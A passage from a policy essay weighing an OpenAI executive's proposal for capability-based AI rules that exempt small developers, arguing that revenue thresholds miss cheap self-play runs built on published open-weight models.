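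Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants national rules that depend on capability. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* proposes applying them to the few well-resourced laboratories that develop the most capable systems, and exempting start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. It also lists state laws and bills that OpenAI has supported, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

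The argument for an exemption is reasonable. A university group cannot staff an alert desk day and night, and most of its experiments are harmless. Its models are also usually weaker than those of the largest companies, so a surprising new skill is less likely to be dangerous. Without an exemption, the rules might leave open-ended research to the few companies that could afford to comply.

However, revenue is a poor indicator of who can carry out such a run. Suppose a rented chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second and costs 3 dollars an hour. At the upper estimate of $3.1 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, Absolute Zero's self-play would take about 215 chip-hours and cost roughly 650 dollars. The researchers did not pay for the expensive part, which was Alibaba's pretraining.

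A small developer's run therefore depends heavily on the models that larger companies publish. A rule could require large developers to test how much a model gains from brief self-play before they publish its weights, although the result would be only a lower bound on what others might achieve. Lehane expects open models to come closer to today's frontier and spread widely. If he is right, a small company could start from a much stronger model than Absolute Zero did, while its revenue and computing budget stay far below any limit.
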